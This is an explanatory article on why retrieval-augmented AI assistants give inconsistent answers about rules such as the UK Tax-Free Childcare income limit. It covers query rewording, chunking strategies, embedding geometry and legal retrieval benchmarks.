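# How retrieval makes AI answers about rules and entitlements vary

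## What happens between a question about a rule and the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a collection of text (the corpus) for passages relevant to a question, and a language model (the generator) then writes an answer from them. The method appeals to people who have to answer questions about benefits, taxes or tenancy law because readers can look up a passage of official guidance and check it. A language model working alone relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, and several research tools for lawyers use RAG.

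Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and connected a search over these to a small language model. They also showed that replacing the stored text updated the system's answers, which is useful where rules change every April. On one set of test questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the passages it had found contained the answer. The language model drew those answers from its training, so the passages influence an answer but do not limit what it can contain.

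### A parent on £101,000

Suppose a parent gets Tax-Free Childcare, a UK scheme that adds government money to what working parents pay for childcare. The parent's pay is about to rise to £101,000 a year. Will they still qualify for the scheme?

Under the rule on GOV.UK in November 2026, the answer is normally no, but the guide's opening page is not enough to show this. That page, *Tax-Free Childcare*, gives the general entitlement: the government adds £2 for every £8 the parent pays in, up to £2,000 a year for each child, or £4,000 for a disabled child. It does not mention the figure £100,000, which is in the income limit on the next page, *Check if you're eligible*. Parents cannot claim if they or their partner expects an adjusted net income above that amount for the current tax year.

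A family loses Tax-Free Childcare and the 30 funded hours for working parents all at once when one parent's income crosses the limit. *Childcare support could be substantially improved without substantial Government cost* (2026), a summary from the Centre for Analysis of Social Exclusion (CASE) at the London School of Economics, describes this as one of the "cliff edges" in childcare support. A wrong "yes" can leave a household budgeting for money that will not come, and a wrong "no" is costly too, because some parents on £101,000 do qualify.

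They qualify because the rule uses adjusted net income, which can be lower than pay. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, explains in *Personal Allowances* that adjusted net income is total taxable income minus certain items, including Gift Aid donations and pension contributions. If the pension provider has already claimed basic-rate tax relief, each £1 the parent paid in reduces adjusted net income by £1.25. An £800 contribution therefore reduces £101,000 to exactly £100,000, and the rule bars only income above that.

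Eligibility also depends on when the parent makes the declaration. Under section 10 of the *Childcare Payments Act 2014*, the test is the income the parent expects, on that day, for the current tax year. Parents renew the declaration every three months. Someone whose salary rises from £95,000 to £101,000 halfway through the tax year will earn £98,000 that year, so they pass the test until the next tax year begins.

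In this example, the parent earns £101,000 over the whole tax year, with no other income and nothing to deduct, so the answer is no. The £100,000 limit is the governing provision, meaning the section of law or guidance that decides the question, including any exception that applies.

### From the document store to the answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software reduces each web page or PDF to clean text and cuts the text into passages, or chunks, short enough to search separately. Passages have no standard length. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares passages of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and checks at each size whether the correct answer survived the cutting.

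An embedding model then converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model in that study produces 384 numbers per passage. The software stores the lists in an index it can search quickly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that the model usually embeds each passage in isolation, so the numbers don't reflect the rest of the document. The GOV.UK line with the £100,000 limit does not contain the words "Tax-Free Childcare". If the page is split just above that line, the scheme's name may end up in a different passage from the limit.

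When the parent types the question, the system embeds it with the same model and gives every passage a similarity score, which measures how close the passage's embedding is to the question's. It then keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, and drops the rest. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this step the "primary decision-making component" of such a system. Often k is small. In the main experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) it is five, so a passage ranked sixth contributes nothing, even if it scored almost as high as the fifth.

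The last step is writing the answer. The system in that paper puts the five passages into a prompt in their original document order, adds the question and an instruction to answer from the context, and sends the prompt to the generator, OpenAI's GPT-5.

If the top five passages include the line with the limit, a competent generator will answer no. But all five might come from elsewhere in the guide and cover the £2 top-up, the condition that parents usually need to be working, the child's age and the three-monthly renewal. They might also include the part of the eligibility page headed "Your income", which looks like the right place but gives only the minimum a parent must expect to earn, £2,643.68 over the next three months for those aged 21 or over. A parent on £101,000 earns well above that. Every passage would then suggest that the answer is yes, and the generator could support each sentence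 of a wrong answer with genuine official text. This is a constructed case, not a recorded failure, but it could happen without any fault in the generator.

### Two ways to search

Keyword search is the older technique, and BM25 is its standard formula. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Words that are rare in the corpus count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also corrects for length, since a long passage will contain more of the words by chance. BM25 works well for section numbers, form names and technical terms. It does badly with the parent's question. In a corpus about childcare support, the words "tax-free childcare" occur in many passages, so they carry little weight. The most distinctive item in the question, "£101,000", matches nothing because the official figure is £100,000.

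Embedding search compares the approximate meaning of texts, so it can connect "my pay is going up" with "expected adjusted net income" although the phrases share no words. But a high score indicates that two texts are about similar things, and the passage on minimum earnings is about a parent's income just as much as the passage on the limit is. The score also doesn't show whether 101,000 is more than 100,000. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing both kinds of index so that one search, usually called hybrid search, can catch both exact terms and paraphrases.

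### Why rules are hard to find

Legal drafters spread the answer to a simple question across several provisions, whereas an encyclopedia article tends to put it in one place. Section 1 of the Childcare Payments Act creates the entitlement and refers to section 3 for who is eligible. Section 3 refers to the conditions in sections 6 to 13. Section 10 contains the income condition but leaves the figure to regulations. The £100,000 figure is in regulation 15 of *The Childcare Payments (Eligibility) Regulations 2015*, which takes its definition of adjusted net income from section 58 of the Income Tax Act 2007, *Meaning of “adjusted net income”*. A lawyer follows these references, but ranking passages by their resemblance to the question doesn't involve following them. The word "childcare" does not appear in the body of either section 10 or regulation 15.

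Plain-language guidance puts the entitlement and its exception closer together, but they are still separated. In the printable version of *Tax-Free Childcare*, which joins the pages of the guide into one text, roughly 500 words separate the £2 top-up from the £100,000 limit. At 100 words a passage, as in the system of Lewis and colleagues, the two would be about five passages apart. HMRC's page on adjusted net income also mentions £100,000, but in connection with the Personal Allowance (the income on which a person pays no tax) and never with childcare. A search for "adjusted net income" and "£100,000" can therefore return the Personal Allowance rule instead of the childcare one.

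Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Regulation 15 of *The Childcare Payments (Eligibility) Regulations 2015*, as first made, has almost the same wording as today's text but ties the income limit to the additional rate of income tax, which then began at £150,000. A parent on £101,000 was within that limit but is over the current one, and the official legislation website publishes both versions. Guidance pages also go out of date. On Best Start in Life's *Eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare*, a government page updated in April 2026, a parent who starts a job between October and January can apply from 1 September. On an older Childcare Choices page with much of the same wording, a parent applies within 31 days of starting work. Schemes can also differ in the places they cover. Tax-Free Childcare covers the whole UK, while the free hours that the same guide offers as an alternative are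 for families in England.

People talk about salary and pay rises, but the official term is "adjusted net income". A parent posting on HMRC's forum as harrietking23, in *Calculating adjusted net income for tax free childcare/15 free hours*, listed a salary of £100,000, health insurance worth £812.76 a year and pension payments of £146.76 a month, and asked for help calculating their adjusted net income. (The pension payments alone take off at least £1,761, which puts the result below £100,000.) That parent knew the official term, but many will not, and official writers do not always use it either. In HMRC's summer 2026 press release *Make the most of Playday with Tax-Free Childcare*, the condition is that parents "each earn no more than £100,000". A parent on £101,000 who has put £800 into a pension would seem to fail that condition but meets the one in the regulation. A corpus that contains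 both texts has two official answers for that parent, and the wording of the question may decide which one reaches the generator.

### Which differences matter

Two parents with incomes of £101,000 who ask about Tax-Free Childcare should get different answers if one mentions an £800 pension contribution and the other has none.

Answers can also differ only in how they are presented. One parent gets a single sentence and the other gets three paragraphs with a link, but both learn that the money will stop. This is mostly harmless, although a long answer can make the main point hard to find.

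The problem arises with equivalent questions, which state the same relevant facts in different words and so should get the same substantive answer. "Will I keep tax-free childcare if my pay goes up to £101,000?" and "I'm about to earn £101k, does that affect my childcare top-up?" are equivalent. If one parent is told they will keep the top-up and the other that they will lose it, one of them has been given bad advice. A difference between answers is substantive, not just stylistic, if it would change what a sensible person does next, though the boundary is not always sharp. Neither question mentions pension contributions, so one answer might say that the parent will lose the top-up, and another that they will lose it unless pension contributions bring their adjusted net income down to £100,000. Both answers reach the same verdict, but the difference is substantive because the second could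 lead a parent to pay £800 into a pension and keep up to £2,000 a year for each child.

Answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose two systems each answer ten rewordings of the childcare question, to which the correct answer is no. One finds only the general entitlement each time and answers yes all ten times, so it is consistent but always wrong. The other answers no seven times and yes three times, so it is less consistent but usually right. Inconsistency does show that there is an error, because contradictory answers to equivalent questions cannot both be correct. Testing for it is useful because even someone who does not know the rule can detect the error. But a remedy that only makes answers more consistent may lead a system to give the wrong answer every time.

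The generator also causes variation. It writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Many systems then draw from those probabilities at random, so the same question with the same passages can produce a different answer. Operators can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking* sets it to 0 for "deterministic generation", meaning that the model always takes the most likely token. Even then, some hosted models vary from run to run, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. Retrieval variance is the part of the disagreement that arises because different passages reached the generator. To separate it from the rest, a tester can run the generator repeatedly on the same passages, and any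 disagreement that remains comes from the generator.

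## Why does rewording a question change the passages found?

Rewording a question changes its embedding, which changes the similarity score of every passage in the corpus. Many of these changes are small, but if a passage is near the top-k cut-off, a small change can remove it from the results.

### How the score works

It helps to think of each embedding as an arrow, with all the arrows starting from the same point. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the question's arrow and the passage's. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

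cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding, p is the passage's, and d is how many numbers each one contains. Most current models produce embeddings of length 1, so the division makes no difference.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose a question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), passage A has (0.8, 0.6) and passage B has (0, 1). Measured by cosine similarity to the question, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.80. If rewording the question changes its embedding to (0.28, 0.96), A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.96. The two versions of the question are close by the same measure, with a cosine of 0.94, but a system that keeps only the best passage would return A for the first and B for the second.

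### When is the selection safe?

Let e be the largest amount by which a rewording moves any passage's score. In the worst case, the passage at rank k loses e and the passage at rank k+1 gains e, so the gap between them shrinks by 2e. If the gap was larger than 2e, every selected passage still scores above every excluded one, so the selection cannot change. If the gap was smaller, the selection may change. *PAGR* (2026) gives a short proof of this condition and warns that a stable selection may still be wrong, because an embedding model with a systematic bias will make the same mistake every time.

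For embeddings of length 1, e is at most the distance between the original question q and the reworded question q′, because a passage's score changes by (q′ − q) · p, which can't exceed that distance. The distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between the two questions. At a cosine of 0.95 it is √0.1, or about 0.32, so only a gap above 0.63 would guarantee the same passages. If the gap is 0.01, the guarantee requires a cosine of at least about 0.99999, which in practice means the two questions are almost the same text.

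This is a worst case, and most changes will be smaller. If the question moved in a random direction, a passage's score would typically change by about 0.016 in a model with 384 numbers per embedding, which is still more than the gap of 0.01. Everyday words tend to move a question towards passages that contain everyday words, so the direction is not random. The ranking depends on how the scores change relative to each other, so it would stay the same if every passage lost 0.1.

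Small gaps between scores seem to be normal. The best measurements come from work on quantization, which means rounding the numbers inside a model to save memory. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, rounded several models to 4 bits and compared the gap between the first and second results with the largest change in any score. For 94% to 100% of searches, the gap was too small to guarantee that the first result would stay first. The gaps further down the ranking, where the top-k cut-off falls, were about ten times too small for the guarantee to be useful in practice. The researchers attribute the small gaps to training, which teaches an embedding model to score a relevant passage above a sample of irrelevant ones but does not push the best passage away from the second best.

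One of their experiments comes close to a test of rewording. They rounded only the model that embeds the question, so each question kept the same words but its embedding moved slightly. They left the passages unchanged and used a generator that always chose the most likely token, so any change in the answers came from retrieval. Across 2,255 general-knowledge questions, between 24% and 32% of the answers changed, depending on the rounding method. Accuracy moved by at most 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of these changes. The percentages don't carry over to rewording, which may move an embedding by more or less than rounding does.

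### The same pay rise in two wordings

Suppose two parents who use Tax-Free Childcare ask about a pay rise. One has read the official guide and asks, "Does an increase in my adjusted net income affect my eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare?" The other asks, "I've had a pay rise, do I still get help with nursery fees?" Neither gives a figure, so a good answer to both is that the help continues unless their adjusted net income for the tax year will be over £100,000. The second parent might also mean the 30 funded hours, which have the same limit.

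The corpus in this example has five passages and the system keeps three. All the scores are invented.

| Passage | Score for the formal question | Score for the pay-rise question |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 income limit | 0.74 (1st) | 0.62 (4th) |
| Minimum earnings | 0.72 (2nd) | 0.63 (3rd) |
| Three-monthly renewal | 0.69 (3rd) | 0.57 (5th) |
| £2 top-up for every £8 | 0.68 (4th) | 0.65 (2nd) |
| Childcare the scheme can pay for, such as nurseries | 0.61 (5th) | 0.66 (1st) |

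For the formal question, the generator receives the passage on the income limit and can give the right answer. For the pay-rise question, that passage ranks fourth, 0.01 behind the passage on minimum earnings, so the generator doesn't receive it. From the three passages it does receive, it could easily answer, "Yes, as long as you earn at least £2,643.68 over the next three months."

The largest change in any score is 0.12, so only a gap of more than 0.24 between third and fourth place would have guaranteed the same selection. The gap for the formal question was 0.01. The two searches found five different passages in total, one of which appeared in both, so their retrieval overlap (the passages in both results divided by the passages in either) is 0.2.

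The search no longer found the income limit because the pay-rise question contained the word "nursery" but not "adjusted net income" or "eligibility". The question is clear to a person, and a help-desk adviser would probably ask how much the parent now earns.

### Everyday words and legal words

People describe what happened to them, while legislation is written in general categories. *STARD* (2024), a collection of real questions from the public about Chinese law, includes one about what to do after being bitten by another person's pet. To find the right provision, the annotators had to reword the bite as "causing damage to other" and the pet as "domestic animals", the terms used in the Civil Code.

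Searches about American benefits have the same problem. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, wrote 25 questions about federal benefits, once in official language and once in plain language. On average, the official versions shared 63% of their content words with the correct passage, and the plain versions shared 11%. For example, people write "food stamps", while the rules use "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program". With BM25, a word-matching search method, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top five fell from 100% for the official versions to 44% for the plain ones. All three search methods in the study depend on matching words, so the results do not show how embedding search would perform. Sapru also wrote the questions instead of collecting them from claimants.

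Embeddings help only in part, although their purpose is to place "food stamps" near the official name. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that embedding models still give higher scores to short passages and to passages that repeat the question's exact words, even when another passage contains the answer. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) found that conversational wording lowered the ranking quality of embedding search by 11.6% in a test on COVID-19 research papers.

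Legal questions are hard to match to the right passage even when experts write them. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) presents two sets of questions for which legal researchers or law students had marked the text that supports the answer. One set has 6,853 yes/no questions about housing law in US states and territories, and the other uses practice and past questions from the American bar exam. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word similarity between question and correct passage averaged 0.09 for housing and 0.07 for the bar exam, compared with 0.26 and 0.27 for two widely used sets of general-knowledge questions.

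| Questions | BM25 | Embedding search (E5-large-v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Housing law, at least one correct statute found | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 40.4% | 68.7% |

The table gives the share of correct passages in the top ten, except for housing, where finding one correct statute counted as a success. Even by this looser measure, embedding search found no correct statute for about half of the housing questions, although it searched only the law of the right state or territory. It would probably do worse on questions from tenants, since legally trained researchers wrote the housing questions.

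Zheng and colleagues also tested whether better wording would solve the problem. They had a language model paraphrase the long bar exam questions in simpler language, but this did not improve the search and sometimes made it slightly worse. The search improved when the model instead identified the legal issue, suggested rules that might apply and added these to the question. The share of correct passages in the top ten then rose by 6.3 percentage points for BM25 and 8.9 for E5-large-v2. So synonyms are only part of the difficulty. In the childcare example, replacing "pay rise" with "increase in income" would help a little, but the question would also need to mention that a benefit for working parents might have an upper income limit, and a parent who doesn't know about such a limit has no reason to mention it.

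People without legal training also leave out facts. In *LexPilot* (2026), a study of legal assistants for Chinese civil cases, 16 undergraduates read about a real dispute for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, and the other eight included 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests a limit on what any search can do. When a fact is missing, the assistant may need to ask for it.

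### Extra details and other languages

Many people include details that don't affect the answer to their question. A parent might type, "I'm a nurse in Leeds, my mum used to look after my son but she's moved away, and I've just had a pay rise. Do I still get help with nursery fees?" The system makes one embedding from the whole message, so the mention of the grandmother affects the score of every passage. It could lift a passage about childcare by relatives into the top three and push out the passage about the income limit. Keyword search has a similar weakness, because each extra word adds to the score of any passage that contains it.

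A model can learn to give such details less weight. *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026) describes an embedding model that was given 13 statements about a user along with the question "Is it suitable for me?", which followed a conversation about double cleansing. The statements about the user's skin influenced the embedding most, while those about travel, work and water intake had little effect. This is one example from a model built for the task, so it does not show how often an ordinary embedding model would do the same. It is also hard to decide in advance which details are irrelevant. "Leeds" matters for the free hours because it places the parent in England, even though it looks like background.

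Language also affects which passage comes first. *Towards Building a Trustworthy RAG-Based Chatbot for the Italian Public Administration* (Mala, Di Maio and colleagues, 2025) compared how often seven embedding models ranked the correct passage first, for an assistant meant to help government staff with technical manuals. The three models trained on Italian did so for 66%, 70% and 81% of questions. The best multilingual model scored 88% on the Italian text and 89% after the team translated both questions and passages into English. Another multilingual model fell from 86% to 72% after the translation. For at least 14% of the questions, that model ranked the correct passage first in Italian but not in English, although the translation was supposed to keep the content the same.

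These results are weak evidence about official documents. Mala and colleagues had no marked passages for the real manuals and used questions that a language model had generated from Wikipedia. Their sample size is unclear because they describe taking 50 examples from each of ten groups, which would make 500, but report about 1,000. They also searched Italian text only with Italian questions and English text only with English questions, so they did not test searches across two languages, such as when a resident asks in Polish about an Italian rule.

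### When the software rewrites the question

In a conversation, people rely on what they have already said. After asking about Tax-Free Childcare, a parent may type, "And if I earn more?" This is almost useless as a search on its own, so many conversational systems first have a language model rewrite it as a complete question, such as "Does earning more affect eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare?" The system then searches with the rewritten question, which the parent may never see.

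Rewriting a question with a language model can reduce variation if it turns many different phrasings into the same standard question, but it can also add variation, because the model may write something different each time. In *Investigating LLM Variability in Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval*, Lupart, van Dijk and colleagues (2025) repeated identical experiments, using 176 questions from conversations and a collection of 116.8 million passages, and found that the results differed by several percentage points. One of their measures is higher when the first relevant passage is nearer the top of the list. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter and BM25 as the search method, it averaged 36.1 out of 100 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75. Each run's score is an average over all the questions, so the results for a single question can vary much more.

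The variation was mostly near the top of the ranking. The share of relevant passages found anywhere in the top 1,000 had a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, so the search found much the same share of the relevant material each time but put different passages first. A RAG system with k set to five keeps only the top five passages, which are in the part of the ranking that varies most.

Lupart and colleagues also tested giving the rewriter personal facts about the user. In one conversation, "Which one do you suggest for my mom?" became a question about Turkish souvenirs for someone who collects antique crystals and porcelains. When people chose the relevant facts and GPT-4o mini rewrote the question, BM25 found 48.0% of the relevant passages in its top 1,000, compared with 47.1% without any personal facts. When the same model chose the facts and rewrote the question in one step, the figure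 dropped to 39.6%. Personal facts can therefore improve a search slightly, but choosing them poorly can worsen it by much more.

The operator's instructions to the rewriter also affect which passages are found. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) includes a cautious instruction, which requires the model to preserve all names, numbers and technical terms exactly, and an aggressive one, which lets it add "clarifying context". For the childcare question, the added context might be the official name of the scheme, but it might also be the name of the wrong scheme, in which case the system will find passages about the wrong rule. *LegalMALR* (2026), a system for searching Chinese statutes, uses several interpretations of a question because a single rewrite typically misses some of the legal issues the question could raise.

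A fixed glossary avoids the randomness. Sapru's glossary adds "supplemental nutrition assistance program" whenever someone writes "food stamps", and an agency can read and correct every entry. The glossary raised the share of plain-language questions with a correct passage in the top five from 44% to 80%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the glossary and the plain-language questions came from the same process. Other possible fixes include hybrid search and a reranker, which is a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question.

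### Is one embedding per question enough?

A well-known result suggests that the problem may go deeper than wording. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that embeddings of a given size cannot retrieve every possible combination of passages with a clear gap in score. Suppose a corpus has n passages, all with embeddings of length 1, and that for every set of k passages some question scores all of them at least 2γ above the rest. Then the number of values in each embedding, d, must satisfy

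d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages.

To see why, take two questions that retrieve different sets. Some passage i is only in the first question's set, and some passage j is only in the second's. Passage i scores at least 2γ higher than j for the first question and at least 2γ lower for the second, so the difference between their scores changes by at least 4γ. Passage embeddings have length 1, so any two are at most 2 apart, and the question embeddings must therefore be at least 2γ apart. If we pick one question for each set, the balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, so by comparing volumes, there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

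The gap of 2γ is the same kind that protects a selection against rewording. A larger gap makes each selection steadier but allows fewer different selections. Weller and colleagues use a γ of 0.1, which gives a gap of 0.2. Even a gap that large guarantees the same passages only if the two wordings have a cosine similarity above 0.995.

The minimum embedding size is modest for the number of passages a government assistant would normally retrieve. With 10,000 passages and k set to 10, the formula gives a minimum of 33 values per embedding, and even small models produce 384. With a million passages and k set to 1,000, the minimum is 3,296, which is near the top of the range in current use. Real requirements are higher than these minimums. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings of 100 passages directly, without a language model, they needed more than 18 values to retrieve every pair, although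 the formula gives 4.

The researchers also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what people like and questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two correct texts, and together the questions cover nearly every pair from a group of 46 texts. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct texts in their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. BM25 did well because the questions and texts used the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in the texts with synonyms on a smaller version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models.

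The proof concerns a system that must be able to return every combination of passages, so it does not show that embedding search must fail on ordinary questions about benefits or tax. Most combinations are of no use to anyone, such as the childcare income limit, the fee for a fishing licence and the rules on parking fines. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kinds of combination will fail. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, are more optimistic about embedding size. They prove that, if each question has at most k relevant passages in a corpus of n, embeddings with a number of values proportional to k × log n can achieve a gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant passages of the same order as the best that embeddings of any size could guarantee for every combination. A corpus can therefore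 grow enormously while the embeddings grow only a little. Their proof shows that such embeddings exist, but not that a model will learn them.

Newer evidence suggests that the weak point is the embedding of the question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the passage embeddings fixed and used the known correct passages to search for the best embedding of each question. On nearly all of the 20 sets of test questions, these ideal embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the correct passages. Real models' embeddings rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. The ideal embeddings depend on knowing the answer, so it may be impossible for any model to match them. Some of the test questions also require much more reasoning than the childcare question.

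Extra training did not close the gap. Wikum and colleagues trained one large model on the reasoning questions until it found 98% of the correct passages for those it had practised on, but it found about 25% for new questions on the same subjects. People asking about their own benefits will nearly always use wording the model has not practised on.

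## How does the way a regulation is cut up change what is found?

Cutting the documents differently changes the passages that can be retrieved, so even an identical question can return different text. Rewording the question changes its embedding but leaves the passages the same. Cuts do the most damage when they separate a rule from its exception.

### A rule cut in two

Here is a simplified version of the childcare rule:

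> You are entitled to Tax-Free Childcare if you work and pay someone approved to look after your child, unless you or your partner expects an adjusted net income above £100,000 for the current tax year.

The rule has 35 words. If the software starts a new passage every 18 words, the first passage ends at "your child" and the second begins at "unless". Real passages are longer, but a boundary can still fall between a rule and its exception.

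Suppose the system keeps only the best-matching passage, and two parents ask about Tax-Free Childcare. One types, "I work and pay a childminder to look after my child. Am I entitled to Tax-Free Childcare with an income of £101,000?" The other types, "Is an adjusted net income of £101,000 above the limit for Tax-Free Childcare? I work and use a childminder." Neither parent has anything to deduct from their income, so the questions are equivalent. The first shares most of its wording with the entitlement passage, so the generator probably receives only that passage and answers yes. The second is closer to the exception passage, which supports the right answer but doesn't name the scheme it belongs to.

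Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026), in *Chunking German Legal Code*, give a real example from the German Civil Code. Under § 112, a minor whose legal representative has authorised them to run a business can make the contracts that the business requires. The next sentence excludes transactions for which the representative would need the family court's approval. One method they tested used a language model to decide where to split the text, and it separated the rule from this exception. Software that splits text by meaning can therefore make the same mistake as software that splits it by word count.

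### Four ways to cut

Fixed-length cutting starts a new passage after a set number of words, tokens or characters. It is quick and works on any document, but the boundaries can fall anywhere. Many systems therefore repeat the end of each passage at the start of the next, called overlap. This keeps an exception with its rule only if the repeated text is long enough to include the rule. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap brought no measurable benefit and made indexing more expensive, although the test used general-knowledge questions, where exceptions matter less.

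Recursive splitting divides text at paragraph breaks, then tries line breaks, sentences and finally words if a piece is still too long. This would keep the 35-word childcare rule together. It works less well on long statutes, because the length limit still determines which paragraphs share a passage. In *StrucChunk*, Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) found that 7.7% of recursive boundaries fell at the start or end of a section in India's Code of Criminal Procedure, and 2.8% did in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One passage began "(a) where he is accused", with nothing to show that it came from section 167.

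The third method cuts at statutory sections, so each passage is a unit the legislature chose. This requires software that recognises the section numbering, and that software can fail. The parser Singh and colleagues used missed several sections of the Code of Criminal Procedure, including 145 and 195, so no search could have found them.

A system can also search short passages but give the generator the whole parent section when one matches. A search that finds the childcare entitlement would then also return the exception, if both are in the same section. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for labour law, does something similar for provisos, which are clauses that qualify a rule. It makes each proviso a separate passage and links it to its parent. The link helps only if the system follows it in both directions, so that a search that finds the rule also fetches the proviso.

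None of these methods is enough when the exception is in separate legislation, as the £100,000 childcare limit is. *NitiBench* (2025), a set of tests on Thai financial and tax law, includes a system that automatically fetches the sections that a retrieved section refers to, but this had no clear effect on the results.

### Short passages or long ones?

A short passage can match a question closely because its embedding reflects one rule, but it may omit the exception or the name of the scheme. A long passage includes more context, but its single embedding has to represent several rules.

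As a simple model of this blurring, suppose a passage contains n rules on unrelated subjects, each with an embedding at right angles to the others, and the passage's embedding points in the direction of their average. A question that matches one rule perfectly would score 1 against that rule alone but 1/√n against the combined passage, which is 0.71 for two rules and 0.5 for four. A passage about a single, loosely related rule could easily score higher. The loss should be smaller in practice, because embedding models do not simply average and neighbouring rules usually have something in common.

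Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of cutting up the whole Civil Code, which has about 2,400 sections. They used 525 questions based on real problems from people without legal training. One concerned a tenant who had moved to Berlin and was still waiting for her deposit. They counted how many of the relevant sections appeared among the ten that each method ranked highest. Cutting at subsections found 47% of them on average and cutting at sections found 46%. Sentences came next, along with "propositions", which are statements that a language model extracts from the text. Cutting at sections did not differ significantly from using subsections, sentences or propositions, but was significantly better than all the other methods. Fixed-length passages did badly, and the longest came last.

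The simplest methods were also fast. Indexing the Code by section took 51 seconds, while having a language model choose the boundaries took more than nine hours and gave some of the worst results. Even the best method missed over half of the relevant sections, so matching everyday questions to legal text remains difficult even when the text is cut up well.

This test can't show whether short passages lose exceptions, because the researchers traced every match back to its full section before scoring it. For example, subsection 1 of § 122 requires someone who withdraws from a declaration on certain grounds to pay compensation, and subsection 2 removes that duty if the other party knew or should have known of the grounds. A system that splits the text at subsections and delivers only the matching one could give the generator the duty without the exception, but the test would still count § 122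 as found.

In *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026) used the facts of 12,037 cases from Germany's Federal Court of Justice to search 58 federal codes, and checked whether the top five passages included the provisions that the court cited. To account for passage length, they divided the share of provisions found, matched down to the subsection, by the average passage length in thousands of words. Single sentences scored 2.28 by this measure. Whole sections scored 0.92, hardly better than the 0.85 for 100-word passages, which ignore the codes' structure.

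However, the scoring favours sentences. If a court cited a subsection, finding any sentence from it counted as a success, so a search that found a rule but missed its exception would get full marks.

Siddig and colleagues also measured how much text attaching the parent section adds. It raised the average passage from 70.6 words to 415. The score per 1,000 words fell from 1.36 to 0.36, so they treat the addition as not worthwhile. But their figures imply that the share of cited provisions found rose from about 10% to about 15%. The extra provisions were elsewhere in the same section, where drafters often put exceptions, so finding them could justify the longer passages for a benefits assistant. Five passages of 415 words come to about 2,100 words. Bennani found that answers got worse beyond roughly 2,500 tokens, which is a little under 2,100 words in English, but that test used a small generator.

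### When the passage comes from the wrong document

A passage can closely match the question but come from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this document-level retrieval mismatch and defines it as the share of the top k retrieved passages that do not come from the document containing the correct text. If the system retrieves eight passages and six come from other documents, the mismatch is 75%.

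The researchers measured the mismatch on LegalBench-RAG, a set of legal questions for which the correct text is already marked. It combines four datasets, covering general contracts (CUAD), merger agreements (MAUD), non-disclosure agreements (ContractNLI) and the privacy policies of mobile apps (PrivacyQA). The researchers split the documents recursively into passages of up to 500 characters, without overlap, and ranked the passages by embedding similarity. For the non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, the mismatch was above 95%. Legal experts on the team suggested that these agreements are so standardised that they differ in little besides names and dates.

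Part of that figure may come from how the mismatch is defined. If an agreement yields only 16 passages and k is 64, at least 48 of the results must come from elsewhere, so the mismatch cannot fall below 75%. The researchers used values of k from 1 to 64. The definition doesn't explain failures at the top of the list, however. In the researchers' example, the system was asked whether Evelozcity's agreement allowed the recipient to develop similar information independently, and it returned the heading of another company's agreement. The researchers attribute this to the similar structure of such documents.

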